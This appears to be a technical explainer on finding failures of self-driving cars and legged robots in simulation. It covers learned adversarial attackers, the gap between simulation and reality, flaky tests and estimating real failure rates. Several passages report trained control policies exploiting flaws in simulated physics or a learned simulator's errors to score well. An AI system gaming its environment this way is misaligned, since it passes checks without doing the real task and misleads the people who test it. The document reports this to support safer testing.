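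The attack had limits. In sumo, a wrestler loses if it falls, so the adversary learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One victim fell over in 88 per cent of contests while trying to tackle it, but against the two others the adversary won only 62 and 45 per cent of contests, fewer than normal opponents did. The adversary also did much worse when the wrestlers had four-legged bodies with fewer joints. Gleave and colleagues suggest that a victim is easier to confuse when its opponent controls more of what the victim observes.

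Retraining the runner against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate from 87 to about 10 per cent. But the runner lost its ability to play against a normal blocker unless its retraining included both opponents. New adversaries trained against the retrained runners won at least as often as the original had, but they did so by lying down and tripping the runner. This was some progress, because an adversary now had to physically obstruct the runner and could no longer win just by confusing it.

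### Learned attackers on walking controllers

An attacker can also simulate bad luck, such as a small push that coincides with an error in the robot's estimate of its own tilt. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, trained such attackers against controllers for ANYmal, a four-legged robot. The attacker chooses disturbances step by step, as in adaptive stress testing, but is constrained by fixed limits on the disturbances instead of a model of how likely they are. Its reward falls for every step the robot stays up and rises when the robot tilts, shakes or strains its motors.

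The first target was a simple walking controller, and the attacker could push the robot's body with up to 100 newtons in each horizontal direction. Four standard tests with random pushes of the same maximum strength produced no fall in 1,000 trials. The learned attacker made the robot fall every time. By the rule of three, 1,000 runs without a fall imply that random pushes of this kind cause a fall less than 0.3 per cent of the time. Both results can be true because a random test hardly ever produces the right pushes in the right order.

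People also found the weakness hard to exploit. Shi and colleagues invited 100 volunteers with a background in robotics to topple the simulated robot using joysticks that controlled pushes and commands. Each had five minutes, and three succeeded. The quickest needed 4 seconds on average, while an attacker with similarly restricted information needed 1.4.

The researchers then attacked a much stronger controller, which had helped a team win an underground robotics contest run by DARPA, the American defence research agency. The attacker could change the speed command by up to 0.5 metres per second, shift the robot's estimate of its tilt by up to 3 degrees, and push each foot with up to 15 newtons. No single type of disturbance toppled the robot, but any two together did. The tilt errors are realistic, since the robot's estimate was sometimes wrong by almost 3 degrees on a flat indoor floor.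 An attack that used only commands and tilt errors also made the physical robot lose its balance.

Shi and colleagues had to choose the attacker's reward carefully. When they simply rewarded the attacker for lowering the walking controller's reward, it made the robot walk badly but not fall. A fall ends the episode, while bad walking keeps adding penalties, so the attacker earned more reward by keeping the robot upright.

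Retraining exposed the strong controller to the attacker in 5 per cent of cases and to ordinary random disturbances in the rest. New attackers then failed to topple it, even with tilt errors of up to 5 degrees, and it followed commands about as accurately as before. But retraining may protect only against what the robot has practised. After the simple controller had trained against pushes to one side, a new attacker made it fall by mostly pushing the other way. The failed attacks on the strong controller are therefore encouraging, but they don't prove that no weakness remains.

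*Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) extended this approach to the G1. The attacker can disturb the robot's sensor readings, its map of the ground and its motors, but it is penalized for each step at which it interferes, so it learns to wait for vulnerable moments. In one example, the attacker left the robot alone on flat ground and attacked briefly as it was about to climb stairs, causing the robot to fall.

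The table shows how often controllers completed their tasks in simulation after different kinds of training. The random disturbances and the attacks had the same limits.

| Training | Under random disturbances | Under the learned attacker |
|---|---|---|
| No disturbances | 77.3% | 0% |
| Random disturbances | 94.4% | 0% |
| Selective attacker | 97.4% | 95.7% |

The last column shows that training with random disturbances is not a remedy, although the middle column makes it look like a good one. The 95.7 per cent figure would be more convincing if a new attacker, trained from scratch against the finished controller, had also failed, a check that Gleave and Shi and their colleagues made in their own studies.

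Zhang and colleagues also trained controllers against an attacker that interfered constantly. These controllers became too cautious, and those trained against strong attacks performed worse in undisturbed conditions than controllers trained with random disturbances. Attacks that were too rare didn't help either, because they gave the robot too little to learn from. On a physical G1, the controller trained with selective attacks crossed five kinds of terrain in 90 of 100 attempts, compared with 64 for the one trained with random disturbances. This is good evidence that the training helped with ordinary difficulties as well as artificial attacks.

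Repeated rounds of attack and defence can still leave a robot vulnerable. *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026) had AI agents take turns improving attacks on a simulated humanoid and defences against those attacks. Without attacks, the robot always completed its mission. Against attacks that had stopped an undefended robot, the defended robot completed its mission in only 11 of 90 runs. The defenders fixed particular failures, and later attacks targeted those fixes.

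### Controllers that exploit simulated contact

Tassa and colleagues warn that learning agents exploit flaws in simulated physics. The simulated floor may have such a flaw, giving a foot more grip or bounce than a real floor would. A robot that relies on the extra grip or bounce would fall on a real floor, but tests on the simulated floor would not reveal this failure.

*An Adversarial Multi-Agent Pursuit Game for Locomotor Agility Pretraining* (2026) gives a possible example of agents exploiting a simulator's physics. Simulated robots that trained in a game of tag learned to lunge, dodge and dive, but they often moved in strange ways. Their reward did not favour natural movement. The paper suggests that some of these motions may be effective exploits of the contact model rather than poor play, but it does not measure this. A tester could check by slightly changing the friction and stiffness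 of the simulated contacts and seeing whether the motions still work.

Strange movement does not prove that an agent is exploiting a flaw in the simulator. Gleave and colleagues' contorted blocker almost never won when the runner could not see it, even though the simulated contacts were the same, which suggests that its wins depended on what the runner saw.

The movements that a robot learns to copy can also contain contact errors. Fu, Hu and colleagues adapted recordings of people to the robot's proportions and found that the robot's body sank into the ground 29 per cent of the time on average. The figure fell below 1 per cent after a controller re-enacted the movements in a physics simulator. In one training run with each set, the success rate for getting up was about 85 per cent with the raw movements and 95 per cent with the corrected ones.

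The problem is worse when a neural network replaces the physics engine. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) reports controllers that almost never fell in such simulators but fell in all 80 test runs with ordinary physics.

### When is a fall a catastrophic failure?

Ending an episode at the first fall, as in the 2018 task, also affects what the controller learns. *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (2026) points out that a controller trained this way rarely experiences states from which it can't recover. When it loses its balance, its actions become noisy and inconsistent, which adds to the natural unpredictability of a fall.

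If a controller can get up after a fall, failure can be defined as staying down rather than as falling. Belli and colleagues trained a version of their controller to get up, then pushed the simulated robot every five seconds, changing its speed by 3 to 5 metres per second each time. It recovered from about 98 per cent of the resulting falls, in an average of 1.5 seconds. At that rate, if five pushes in a 30-second run all caused falls and each recovery were independent, the robot would fail to get up at least once in about 10 per cent of runs.

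Some robots stood up on a slope and then slid away, so Xu, Chen and colleagues define recovery as reaching a state from which the robot can keep walking. During training, they measure how far the robot is from such a state by its height and uprightness, the position of its centre of mass over the support area, the bend of its knees, and any slipping or downhill drift. In their strictest test, the robot had to get up, follow a command to walk at 0.25 metres per second and not fall again. UniReLo passed in 98 per cent of runs on flat ground and 89 per cent on the 15-degree slope.

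Fu, Hu and colleagues require the robot's torso to be more than 1 metre high and nearly vertical within five seconds, and to stay that way for another half second. If the robot was walking when a push knocked it down, it then has five seconds to settle, and its typical speed error over the next five seconds must be at most 0.3 metres per second. In simulation, they pushed the robot with 1,600 to 2,000 newtons for 0.3 seconds, enough to accelerate a free body of its weight to more than 7 metres per second. ReLoco met all the conditions in 97 per cent of trials.

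Their tests on a physical robot, the 64.5-kilogram Tiangong 3.0, show how much the failure rate depends on what counts as a failure. They kicked the robot 47 times while it was standing. It stayed up 5 times, fell and got up again 34 times, and shut down 8 times because the impact triggered its hardware protection. If every fall counts as a failure, it failed in at least 34 of the 47 trials, or 72 per cent. If only staying down counts, it never failed while the controller was running, but with 34 recoveries, the rule of three only puts the rate of failing to get up below about 9 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. If protective shutdowns also count, the rate is 8 in 47, or 17 per cent.

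A robot can also damage itself in a fall even if it gets up afterwards. Xu, Li and colleagues measured the force on the robot's body, its acceleration and the forces inside its joints. A robot that went limp hit the ground hardest, with forces of more than 400 newtons, while a robot controlled by FIRM softened the landing by using its arms and turning onto its side. Active control is clearly better than going limp, but it is unclear whether FIRM improves on simpler trained versions. The trained versions' peak joint forces averaged between 41 and 43 newtons, with a spread of about 20 within each version.

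These measurements are a matter of degree, but calculating the failure rate p requires a yes or no for each episode. To count harmful falls, a tester has to set a limit, such as the force that breaks a joint or triggers a shutdown. The search methods would also have to change, because Shi's and Zhang's attackers earn rewards for tipping the robot over and would return many falls that a newer controller handles easily. To find harmful falls, an attacker would need a reward for hard impacts or for keeping the robot on the ground.

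The right definition of a catastrophic failure also depends on where the robot works. A fall followed by a two-second recovery may be a minor interruption in an empty warehouse, but a fall next to a child can be catastrophic however quickly the robot gets up. The forces that Xu, Li and colleagues measured concern damage to the robot, not harm to people nearby.

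## Do failures found in simulation happen on real machines?

Most of the crashes and falls described so far happened only in simulation. An engineer responsible for a real car or robot needs to know which of them would also happen on the physical machine and which physical failures the simulator never produces.

The reality gap is the difference between a simulated run and a physical run of the same situation. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) divides it into three parts. The perception gap is the difference between simulated and real sensor readings, such as flatter lighting in a simulated camera image. The actuation gap is the difference in how the simulated and real machines move in response to the same command, for example when the simulated one turns or accelerates more. The behaviour gap is the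 resulting difference in what the agent does. A simulator with unrealistic images or slightly wrong friction can still show correctly whether the agent would fail on a real machine, as long as the agent behaves in much the same way on both.

The gap between simulation and reality can cause two kinds of error. A false alarm is a failure that happens only in simulation, and engineers may spend time on a fault the real machine doesn't have. A missed failure happens only on the real machine, so engineers don't know there is anything to repair. To count either kind, testers have to run the same agent in the same situation in simulation and on the real machine, and the physical runs are slow and expensive.

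### A pedestrian on a test track

Fremont, Kim and colleagues made this comparison with a full-size car in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020). They built a digital copy of part of GoMentum Station, a test site in California, and used it to test the driving system Apollo. In their scenario, the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates partway and then walks on. Cases differ in how long the pedestrian waits before setting off, how far they walk before hesitating and how long they hesitate. A run counted as unsafe if the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian. The front bumper is 2.1 metres from the centre, so a run could count as unsafe without a collision.

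Of 1,294 randomly drawn cases, 2 per cent were unsafe in simulation. The researchers repeated seven of the cases on the track: two unsafe, three safe but close to unsafe ones, and two comfortably safe. A Lincoln saloon running Apollo drove each case two to five times, while a motorised platform pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road. Setting up the equipment took about eight people half a day, and about 25 runs took another half day.

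| Result in simulation | Closest distance in simulation | Real runs | Unsafe real runs | Closest distance in each real run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2.2 m | 4 | 2, one a collision | 2.1 to 6.2 m |
| Unsafe | 1.9 m | 4 | 3 | 1.6 to 3.2 m |
| Safe, near unsafe cases | 4.1 m | 2 | 0 | 7.2 to 7.9 m |
| Safe, near unsafe cases | 4.8 m | 5 | 0 | 3.4 to 14.4 m |
| Safe, near unsafe cases | 5.9 m | 3 | 1 | 1.9 to 6.4 m |
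| Comfortably safe | 5.5 m | 3 | 0 | 2.8 to 8.5 m |
| Comfortably safe | 6.0 m | 2 | 0 | 6.4 to 9.0 m |

Cases that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe in 5 of 8 real runs (62.5 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 24 to 91 per cent). Cases that were safe in simulation were also safe in 14 of 15 real runs (93 per cent, with an interval of 68 to 99.8 per cent). These intervals treat every run as independent, but repeats of the same case are correlated, so the true uncertainty is larger.

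Even so, the simulation was clearly informative. If simulated and real results were unrelated, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance less than 1 per cent of the time. Both cases that the simulator marked as unsafe were dangerous in at least half of their real runs, so neither was simply a false alarm.

In the one missed failure, the car stayed 5.9 metres from the pedestrian in simulation but came within 1.9 metres in one real run. This failure matters as much as the five confirmed ones because 98 per cent of the simulated cases were safe, so even a low rate of missed failures could account for most of the danger on the road. If the track results held for all 1,294 cases, about five in six unsafe real runs would come from cases that passed in simulation. That estimate is probably too high, because ten of the fifteen runs used cases chosen for being close to unsafe ones. The researchers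 also left out a second group of unsafe cases, with long delays, because the track equipment could not easily reproduce them.

Repeats of the same case varied widely. In one case, the closest distance ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres, and one of the comfortably safe cases once came within 30 centimetres of counting as unsafe. Some of this spread came from the track setup, because the team had to start the dummy by hand when a countdown ended and satellite positioning errors could shift the car's starting point.

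Fremont and colleagues worked out from the logs of four real runs how the dummy had moved, then simulated each run five more times with that motion, so that differences in the dummy's movement would not affect the comparison. They compared the car's paths by the Skorokhod distance, which measures the worst mismatch in position or timing between two paths. A detour of 1 metre gives a distance of 1, as does a delay of 1 second. The real and simulated paths were 5 to 11 apart on average, while repeated simulations of one run were 1 to 4 apart. The simulated car also turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator did not model the effect of a slight slope.

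The researchers replayed the logs of the six unsafe real runs and offered a hypothesis about the cause of each. In four, Apollo planned badly, switching between giving way to the pedestrian and going first. In one, it predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. In the run that ended in a collision, it failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. The researchers diagnosed only the real runs, so it's unclear whether the simulated car failed for the same reasons. If the reasons differed, fixing the simulated fault might not have prevented the real one.

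### Tracing the gap on a small car

A comparison of verdicts shows that a gap exists but not which part of the simulator causes it. Lambertenghi and colleagues looked for the cause by replacing the simulated parts with real ones, a few at a time. They used a small-scale car with a camera and a depth sensor, which drove around indoor tracks with obstacles. They tested it in four set-ups:

- **Simulation:** both the car and its sensor readings are simulated.
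- **Real car, simulated sensors:** the physical car drives around the room while motion-capture cameras track it, and the simulator generates what its sensors would pick up from each position.
- **Mixed reality:** the car uses its real sensors, and a program inserts virtual obstacles into their data.
- **Reality:** the car, its sensors and the obstacles are all real.

They tested an end-to-end driver, which they had trained on real camera images, and a modular driver, which finds obstacles in the depth data, plans a path around them and follows it. The easy track had obstacles on straight sections. The hard track had one obstacle on a bend and another just after it. A third track was in a different room, with a background and floor that were not in the end-to-end driver's training images. The table shows how many runs ended with the car hitting an obstacle or leaving the track.

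| Track and driver | Simulation | Real car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality | Reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, end-to-end | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Easy, modular | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Hard, end-to-end | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Hard, modular | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| New room, end-to-end | 0 of 3 | not tested | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| New room, modular | 0 of 3 | not tested | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

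Simulated and real results matched only when neither had a failure. Simulation predicted five failures on the hard track that didn't happen, and missed every real failure there and in the new room. It did much better on the full-size track, where it correctly identified two dangerous cases.

The false alarms came from the simulated images. When the real car drove with simulated camera images, it still left the track every time, so errors in the simulated motion can't explain the failures. With real images and virtual obstacles, it completed every run. This makes sense because the driving model had learned only from real images.

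In the new room, the real car left the track in all three runs, after about 37 per cent of a lap. The simulated car never did, probably because the simulated images lacked the visual differences that caused the real car's failures.

The researchers could test the cause directly in the modular driver by bypassing its obstacle detection and giving the planner the obstacles' true positions. The real car then completed all 8 runs on the hard track, compared with 4 of 8 when it had to detect the obstacles itself. If obstacle detection made no difference, there would be only about a 4 per cent chance of all four failures falling among the runs that used it. With true positions, the distance between the simulated and real paths also fell, from 1.37 metres to 0.25. The simulator had hidden the weakness by giving the planner cleaner obstacle data than the real sensor could provide.

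The simulated car also moved differently from the real one. Given the same throttle commands, it travelled 30 per cent further, and its left turns were 45 per cent tighter. These errors mattered less than their size suggests, because a driver that observes its position can correct its steering as it goes. Errors in perception are harder to correct because the driver doesn't detect them.

Mixed reality matched the real failure counts on every track. The car can hit virtual obstacles without damage, but it still has to drive in real time in the right place. Mixed reality can therefore check a short list of suspected failures, but it can't replace the millions of simulated runs needed to find rare ones. The test car was also small and drove indoors past stationary obstacles, so the balance between perception and motion errors may differ for a full-size car at speed.

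### What 235 studies measured

There is little evidence on whether failures carry over to real machines, although research on the reality gap is extensive. In their 2026 review of 235 studies of simulated driving tests, Lambertenghi and colleagues found that 179 tried to reduce the gap, for instance by making images more realistic or linking real equipment to the simulator. Far fewer checked how this affects test results.

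| What the studies compared or measured | Number of studies |
|---|---|
| Sensor data or perception | 107 |
| Driving behaviour or paths | 96 |
| Vehicle motion, such as acceleration | 37 |
| Safety outcomes, such as collisions | 34 |

Only 61 studies appear in at least two rows, and only three appear in all four. This matters because a more realistic image makes a test more trustworthy only if it changes the agent's driving in a way that affects whether the agent passes. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that a better image may change nothing, while a small timing error can reverse the result when the car only just stops in time. They could not determine how many of the studies had traced an error through all these steps.

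They recommend building collections of matched simulated and physical runs and publishing all four counts: passes in both, failures in both, false alarms and missed failures. A single agreement rate can hide missed failures. If 95 of 100 cases pass in both and the other five fail only on the real machine, the agreement rate is 95 per cent even though the simulator missed every real failure.

The review covers only peer-reviewed work published in English since 2018, so it leaves out companies' internal comparisons and most industrial reports. Many of the published results would also be hard for outsiders to check, since 188 of the 235 studies released no code, data or other material.

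### Simulators that disagree

A tester without a physical car can at least run the same test in a second simulator. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes a lane-keeping system that failed on one road in the Donkey and BeamNG simulators but not on the same road in Udacity. At least one of these results must be wrong about the real car, but the comparison can't show which.

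Professional simulators disagree too. *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020) compares results from the same driver-assistance tests in PreScan, which concentrates on vehicle physics, and Pro-SiVIC, which specialises in sensor models. Of the three measures used to score the tests, one gave consistent results across the two simulators, one was mostly consistent apart from a few scenarios, and one differed considerably. Measures seemed to agree better if they didn't depend on components, such as sensors, that each company models in its own way. The paper concludes that if a system's performance doesn't carry over to another simulator, it would be "overly optimistic" to expect it to carry over to the real world.

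Agreement between two simulators doesn't prove that a verdict is correct, because both may make the same mistake, such as leaving noise out of the laser scan, and pass an agent that would fail on the real car. Running a second simulator is therefore an easy way to find doubtful verdicts, but it can't replace a physical test.

### Repeated runs that differ

Repeating a test in the same simulator can also give different results. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) found significant differences between repeated CARLA tests with identical starting conditions. According to *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026), a later study by Osikowicz and colleagues found that a third of the driving scenarios they ran in CARLA were potentially "flaky", meaning that their results may vary between runs. In *Machine Learning-based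 Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022), only 1 to 5 per cent of the tests were flaky, depending on the definition of failure. The researchers discarded those tests, which keeps a data set consistent but may remove the cases closest to the boundary between passing and failing.

The software being tested can also make a failure hard to reproduce. *Efficient and Effective Generation of Test Cases for Pedestrian Detection* (2021) reports that many failures found in Apollo could not be reproduced exactly, mainly because Apollo behaves differently from run to run. Fremont and colleagues also attributed the differences between their repeated simulations to Apollo or its connection to the simulator. For a small wheeled robot, *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists further causes, including rounding in the physics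 calculations, variations in the neural network's computing time, and communication delays. A disturbance search can replay a failure exactly only if the tester also controls all these sources of variation.

This variation makes the reality gap harder to measure. Suppose a case ends in a crash half the time in simulation and half the time in reality. The simulator has the crash rate exactly right, but one simulated run and one real run will disagree half the time. Some apparent false alarms and missed failures are therefore due to chance, and a fair comparison has to repeat each case both in simulation and in reality.

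If a case fails in 10 per cent of simulated runs and 50 per cent of real ones, a tester needs about 20 runs of each kind for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The track study needed 10 to 15 minutes per run, so the real runs for a single case would take three to five hours.

### Randomised physics for humanoids

Humanoid robots also have a reality gap, which *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) attributes to errors in simulated friction, motor behaviour, flexibility and time delays. Developers usually use domain randomisation, training the policy in many slightly different simulations instead of trying to make one exact. Each training episode uses new random values for quantities such as friction and the mass of each body part. A policy that keeps the robot upright across the whole range is more likely to do so on the real robot, whose exact values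 are unknown.

Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, explain why this protection is limited. Changing the physics has the same effect on the simulated body as adding an extra torque (turning force) at its joints:

M(q)q̈ + C(q, q̇) + G(q) + τ_contact(s) = τ_input + τ_extra(s).

Here q stands for the joint angles, q̇ and q̈ for their velocities and accelerations, and s for the full state of the robot. The left side adds up the effects of inertia, motion, gravity and contact with the ground, and τ_input is the torque the policy commands. Randomising the physics can add only the torques that the simulator's formulas allow. If the simulator treats every joint as perfectly rigid, no choice of mass or friction will make a joint behave like a spring, although real gears flex and stick.

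Cha and colleagues generate the extra torque with a small neural network instead. They never train this network but give it new random weights at the start of each episode, so the robot faces an arbitrary error that depends on its movements in a consistent way. The error can reach 50 newton-metres at a joint, with up to 80 newtons of force on the body. Half of the simulated robots train with these errors and half with normal physics, because learning a proper gait requires some undisturbed practice.

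The researchers tested the method on TOCABI, a humanoid 1.8 metres tall and weighing about 100 kilograms. They compared it with ordinary randomised physics and with an older method that adds random forces at the joints regardless of the robot's state. The first two columns of results come from 2,048 simulated runs per method, each lasting 20 seconds, with pushes and sensor noise. For the third column, three policies per method had to make the simulated robot walk for 60 seconds on soft, uneven ground with its feet altered. For the last, the physical robot walked on a gym mat 6 centimetres thick.

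| Training method | Failed runs, training conditions | Failed runs, wider conditions | Soft simulated ground | Physical gym mat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised physics | 120 (5.9%) | 216 (10.5%) | All three policies fell within 6 seconds | Every policy fell |
| Random joint forces | 362 (17.7%) | 452 (22.1%) | Two of three policies fell | Some policies succeeded, others fell or veered badly |
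| Random networks | 6 (0.3%) | 33 (1.6%) | No policy fell | Every policy succeeded |

The random networks did best in every test, which is good evidence for the method. Of the other two methods, randomised physics failed less than half as often as random joint forces in the large simulated tests, but did worse on the physical mat. A tester relying on those 2,048 runs would have chosen the wrong one of the two. The simulated test on soft ground ranked all three methods correctly, because it included the kind of difficulty found on the mat.

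Policies from all three methods transferred to the physical robot and followed commands about equally well on an uneven, slippery laboratory floor, so a demonstration there alone would have shown little difference between them.

### The missing fall counts

Cha and colleagues describe the mat results for each policy but don't report how many runs ended in a fall. This is typical of humanoid research, where developers count thousands of falls in simulation but the physical tests are usually demonstrations.

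Belli and colleagues' simulated G1 fell in 21 of 1,024 runs. They show the physical robot walking, turning and sidestepping in one continuous run without a fall, which rules out only fall rates above 95 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. *AGILE* reports that all five of its tasks worked on physical robots, but its developers had no motion-capture system and judged the results by watching. Their main problems were errors in simulated motors and contacts, and policies that commanded movements too aggressive for real motors.

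*HuMBLE* (2026) compares simulation with hardware on three humanoids (two versions of Boston Dynamics' Atlas and a G1) by measuring how closely they follow commands. This is a useful check on the simulator but a poor substitute for counting falls. For example, two versions of Belli and colleagues' controller followed commands about equally well but fell at very different rates.

Some robots do have failure counts from physical trials. *Memory-Efficient Parallel Policy Learning for Collapse-Reactive Retreat via Hybrid Terrain Modeling* (2026) reports five such trials in each of four scenarios in which a Go2W, a four-legged robot with wheels, had to retreat when the ground gave way beneath it. On average, the robot succeeded in more than four of five trials in three scenarios, and it did worst when the surface slipped. Five trials are too few to establish a low failure rate, because even five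 successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45 per cent.

For humanoids, the closest thing to a paired count of simulated and physical failures comes from Zhang and colleagues' tests of two controllers for the G1. The controller trained with random disturbances failed 5.6 per cent of the time under random disturbances in simulation, and in 36 of 100 attempts on physical terrain. The controller trained with selective attacks failed 2.6 per cent of the time in the same simulated test, and in 10 of 100 physical attempts. The second controller failed less often in both settings, but physical failures were about four to six times as common as simulated ones. The terrain and disturbances weren't matched, so nobody can tell how much of that difference comes from the reality gap and how much from a harder test.

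Some physical failures don't occur in a simulator unless its programmers model them. For example, kicks triggered protective shutdowns in Fu, Hu and colleagues' Tiangong robot, but a simulated robot without that protection will keep moving after the same kick.

Starting simulations from states logged on a physical robot can narrow the gap between simulation and reality, and could also help produce paired counts. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, which studies whether a moving humanoid can stop safely, starts each simulation this way, so no simulation error has built up before the stop begins. A tester could do the same with states logged just before a physical fall, run the simulation many times from there, and count how often the simulated robot falls too.

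### A learned simulator trained without falls

The humanoid simulators above calculate motion from physical laws. A learned simulator replaces those laws with a neural network that predicts the robot's next state from its recent states and commands. The network can generate realistic failures only if it has learned how the robot moves during them.

*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, by the independent researcher Joyjeet Singh (November 2026), examines the Robotic World Model, a published learned simulator for the four-legged robot ANYmal D. The data released with the simulator consist of 200 seconds (10,000 time steps) of trotting on flat ground, during which the robot never falls.

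Singh rebuilt several versions of the simulator from this recording, trained walking policies in three of them, and then ran the policies in a MuJoCo physics model of the robot. In the learned simulators, at most about one of 512 episodes (0.2 per cent) ended in a fall. In the physics model, the same policies fell in all 80 episodes. The simulators had been accurate on parts of the recording held out from training, so a standard accuracy check would not have revealed the problem.

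The simulators predicted falls poorly, even when Singh gave them the true sequence of movements leading up to a fall in the physics model. They predicted the fall within the next 0.2 seconds in at most 12 per cent of cases.

Training then made the problem worse because the policies learned to exploit the simulators' errors. The failed policies moved 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the recorded data as the original developers' policy did, into states where the network had no data to base its predictions on.

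Singh also trained new simulators on 6 million time steps from the physics model, including clumsy and random movement, and these made the opposite error of producing too many falls. The developers' policy fell in 1 of 80 episodes in the physics model, but in 23 per cent of episodes in one of the new simulators. After that simulator had trained for twice as long, the figure rose to 39 per cent, even though its predictions up to two seconds ahead were more accurate than those of the released simulator, where the policy never fell. Singh attributes part of the error to design mistakes in the new simulators and to too little training, so the result doesn't show that broader data are useless.

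The best check that took little compute was to take a policy already known to walk, run it in each simulator, and compare its performance there with its performance in the physics model. This was better than short-range prediction error at ranking 19 related simulators by the quality of the policies trained in them. It requires a trusted policy, which a team building its first simulator may not have.

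Singh used no hardware, so the falls in the audit were simulated. The original recording also came from a simulator, and Singh built the MuJoCo model by hand. The audit therefore compares a learned simulator with a physics engine, not with a real robot.

Learned driving simulators could have the same weakness, since recordings of ordinary traffic contain very few crashes. In the 2026 review, Lambertenghi and colleagues also caution that a simulator that matches recorded drives well may still be wrong once the car leaves the recorded path. A car will often have left that path before it crashes.

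## Can a simulated failure rate predict a real one?

Testing the same cases in simulation and in the real world, as Fremont and colleagues did with a pedestrian dummy on a test track, only partly shows how often a real car or robot will fail. The real failure rate also depends on how often each kind of case comes up in real use, and on situations that the simulator leaves out.

### Splitting up the error

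Write r(x) for the chance that the agent fails in case x in reality, and s(x) for the chance that it fails in the same case in simulation. Cases occur in reality with probabilities P_real(x), and the tester draws them with probabilities P_test(x). The real failure rate is then Σ P_real(x) r(x) and the simulated rate is Σ P_test(x) s(x). Adding and subtracting Σ P_real(x) s(x) splits the difference in two:

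p_real − p_sim = Σ P_real(x) [r(x) − s(x)] + Σ [P_real(x) − P_test(x)] s(x).

The first sum is the same-case error. It is the difference between the real and simulated chance of failure in each case, averaged over the cases that occur in reality. The second is the mix error, which comes from testing cases in the wrong proportions.

Even with a perfect simulator, the estimated failure rate can be far off if the mix of simulated trips differs from the mix of real ones. Suppose a car fails on one in 10,000 dry trips and one in 1,000 wet trips, both in simulation and on the road. If 1 per cent of the simulated trips are wet, the simulated rate is 1.1 failures per 10,000 trips. In a city where 10 per cent of trips are wet, the real rate is 1.9 per 10,000.

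The two errors can also cancel. If a simulator makes wet roads too slippery but the tests include too few of them, the simulated failure rate may match the real one by accident. The rates would no longer match if the company moved its cars to a wetter city.

Neither sum covers situations that the simulator can't produce, because s(x) has no value there. If they make up a share u of real episodes, then

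p_real = (1 − u) p_covered + u p_omitted.

Suppose the car fails once in 10,000 trips in the situations that the simulator covers, but one real trip in 1,000 involves something the simulator omits, such as a flooded road. If the car fails on one in ten of those trips, that adds another failure per 10,000 trips. The real failure rate is then about twice the simulated rate, and more runs in the same simulator would never reveal the difference.

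The track study's figures illustrate the same-case error. In simulation, 2 per cent of the cases were unsafe. On the track, 62.5 per cent of the runs of unsafe cases were unsafe too, but so were 6.7 per cent of the runs of cases that had been safe in simulation. If these shares held for all the simulated cases, the real rate would be

0.02 × 0.625 + 0.98 × 0.067 ≈ 0.078,

or 7.8 per cent, nearly four times the simulated rate. False alarms would lower the rate by 0.75 percentage points and missed failures would raise it by 6.5.

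This shows the mechanism but doesn't estimate how often Apollo fails, because the researchers picked the track cases by hand. The 6.7 per cent also comes from a single unsafe run, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 33 per cent. The calculation leaves out the mix error, because it assumes that real pedestrians hesitate as often and for as long as the simulated ones.

A very reliable agent's real failure rate depends almost entirely on how often cases that are safe in simulation fail in reality. Suppose a company wants to show that its car fails less than once in 100,000 trips. Nearly all cases are safe in simulation, so the company has to show that those cases fail on the road less than once in 100,000 times. If it has no other reason to trust the simulated result, then by the rule of three it would need about 300,000 real trips without a failure, as many as it would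 need without a simulator.

### Correcting many simulated runs with a few real ones

When failures are more common, a few real runs can make a large number of simulated ones much more useful. In a method called prediction-powered inference, the tester runs N cases in simulation only, and another n cases both in simulation and in reality. With f for a simulated result and Y for a real one, the estimate is

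p̂ = (1/N) Σ f(xⱼ) + (1/n) Σ [Yᵢ − f(xᵢ)].

The first part is the simulated failure rate, and the second corrects it by the average difference between the real and simulated results in the paired cases. Suppose 12 per cent of 10,000 simulated cases fail. In 100 further cases tested both ways, the agent fails 10 times in simulation and 15 times in reality. The estimate is 12 + (15 − 10) = 17 per cent. The real runs alone would give 15 per cent, but those 100 cases were a little easier than average in simulation, with a failure rate of 10 per cent instead of 12.

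If the paired cases are a random sample of real cases and the other simulated cases come from the same mix, the estimate is right on average, however inaccurate the simulator is. The correction removes the same-case error, but the mix error remains if the tester drew the real cases from the wrong mix.

A poor simulator makes the estimate less precise. For rare yes-or-no failures, the variance of the correction is roughly the share of cases in which the simulated and real results disagree, divided by the number of real runs, n. Using real runs alone, the variance is roughly the real failure rate divided by n. Simulation therefore helps only if false alarms and missed failures together are rarer than real failures. In the track illustration, they make up 7.3 per cent of cases and the real failure rate is 7.8 per cent, so the tester would gain almost no precision.

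Control variates, an older method, multiply the simulated results by a number β, so that the tester can rely on them less when they are less informative. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, a study from the chip company NVIDIA, show that with the best β the variance is

(1/n) [1 − ρ² k/(k + n)] Var(F),

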